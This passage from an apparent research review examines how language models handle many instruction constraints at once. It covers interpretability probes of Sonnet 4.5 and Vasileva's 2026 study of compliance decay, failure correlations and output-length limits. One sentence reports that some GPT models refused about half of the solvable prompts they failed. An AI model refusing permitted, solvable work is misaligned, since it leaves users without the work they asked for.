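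A shared store could supply the banned word or the planned rhyme to different parts of the network for each constraint, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a general constraint check. The closest these experiments come to showing such a check is that the word "damn" appeared in the model's J-space when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. This might be a sign that the model detects when it has broken an instruction. To count as a general check, the same signal would have to appear when the model breaks other constraints and affect what the model does next.

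The method also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. No single token means "exactly three sentences, none of them questions", so a model could represent that condition in a shared form that the method can't detect.

The J-space has limited room. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any one time, and only one or two in any layer. Related words were much less restricted, apparently because the model represented their shared category. The model could hold two concepts at once, but had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept. If constraints compete for space in the same way, models should get worse at satisfying each one as the number of constraints grows.

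### Many constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how compliance changes with the number of constraints. Each prompt contained 1 to 12 constraints from a set of 36, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, avoiding a letter or never repeating a word. A program discarded combinations it identified as impossible, and other programs scored the answers of 15 models.

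For a prompt with k constraints, the average success rate on each constraint was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

At k = 8 this gives 41%, but models met all eight constraints only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied the whole prompt at least half the time with up to six constraints. Twelve of the 15 models reached that rate only with two or fewer.

Success on all the constraints at once could collapse even if each constraint had its own mechanism, so the collapse isn't evidence of a shared resource. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of eight constraints and the failures are independent, it will meet all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The more relevant results are how often failures occur together and how much success on each individual constraint declines.

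Vasileva used a correlation, φ, to measure whether two constraints tend to fail together. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average was only 0.067. The highest values were for pairs that depend on the same part of the output. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Vasileva also reported results for models that select objects in images. The correlation there was 0.89, and most of the shared failures were explained by how accurately the model perceived the scene. This is the pattern we would expect when a common component fails. If one general check switched on for some answers and off for others, failures on text constraints should cluster in the same way, but the pairwise correlations show little sign of this.

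Failures in text are not fully independent, though. If they were, each model's published success rate at eight constraints would imply that about 1.5% of answers meet all eight, averaged across models. The actual figure is almost four times as high, so successes and failures must cluster to some extent. Refusals could be one cause, because a refusal breaks many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Some combinations of constraints are also easier than others.

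The decline on individual constraints is better evidence for a shared resource. If each constraint had a mechanism that shared nothing with the others, adding seven more constraints should not reduce its success rate from about 71% to 41%. Low correlations don't contradict this, because a resource spread thinly over all eight constraints would make each less reliable without making them fail together. A resource that went to some constraints at the expense of others would produce negative correlations, but Vasileva found only one negatively correlated pair among 601.

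But the decline has other possible causes. Constraints can make one another harder to satisfy, even when the combination is possible. For example, avoiding a letter leaves fewer words for spelling out a hidden message, a problem that even a perfect writer would have. Limits on output length also account for some of what looks like limited capacity inside the network. With a larger output budget, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 87.7% of its success rate with each added constraint instead of 73.0%, and could reliably handle four constraints instead of two.

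The case for a general capacity limit also weakened between versions of the work. The argument for it was the ICML abstract's finding, based on 30 constraints and 14 models, that how fast a constraint deteriorates is unrelated to how difficult it is alone (a correlation of −0.03). In the August 2026 version, that correlation is 0.566.

That version emphasizes another explanation, that composition uses up a finite resource the model needs to track constraints throughout an answer. Vasileva bases this on the gap between partial credit and full success. An answer with 48 of 50 required words scores 0.96 for partial credit but fails the test, which suggests that the model understood the constraint but lost track of it. Performance tended to fall faster on constraints with larger gaps, with a correlation of −0.584 between the gap and the slope.

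Yet the three constraints that kept the largest share of their original success rate were avoiding a letter, avoiding a word and never repeating a pair of words, all of which a model has to obey from the first word to the last. Models obeyed a ban on a word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint and 87% of the time alongside at least seven others. Such bans may need little continuous tracking, as Rana's patching results also suggested, because the model only has to act when the word is about to appear. The gap may also depend on how each scoring program awards partial credit.

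In three models, adding a planning step before the answer did not reliably increase the number of constraints they could handle. Giving models five attempts helped, but only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent. The models tended to fail on the same prompts each time, so the failures are not just random.

Attention is one plausible shared resource. A head that spreads its attention evenly over eight constraints can give each a weight of at most 0.125. Vasileva cites *Attend to the Active* (Lv and colleagues, 2026), in which models attended to parts of an instruction that weren't currently relevant. Performance fell from 60% to 48% as the number of subtasks grew, and redirecting attention recovered 6 to 10 percentage points. But a model has many heads, which can attend to different constraints, so the limit on each head doesn't by itself limit the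 model.

Qi and colleagues added only constraints that the model's earlier solution already satisfied, so the constraints could not make a task objectively harder. Success still fell in mathematics, programming and questions that require several facts, and for many kinds of constraint. Separate mechanisms that never interact would not produce this result. The added text may take up attention or other capacity that the model needs for the task, or lead the model to change a solution that needed no change.
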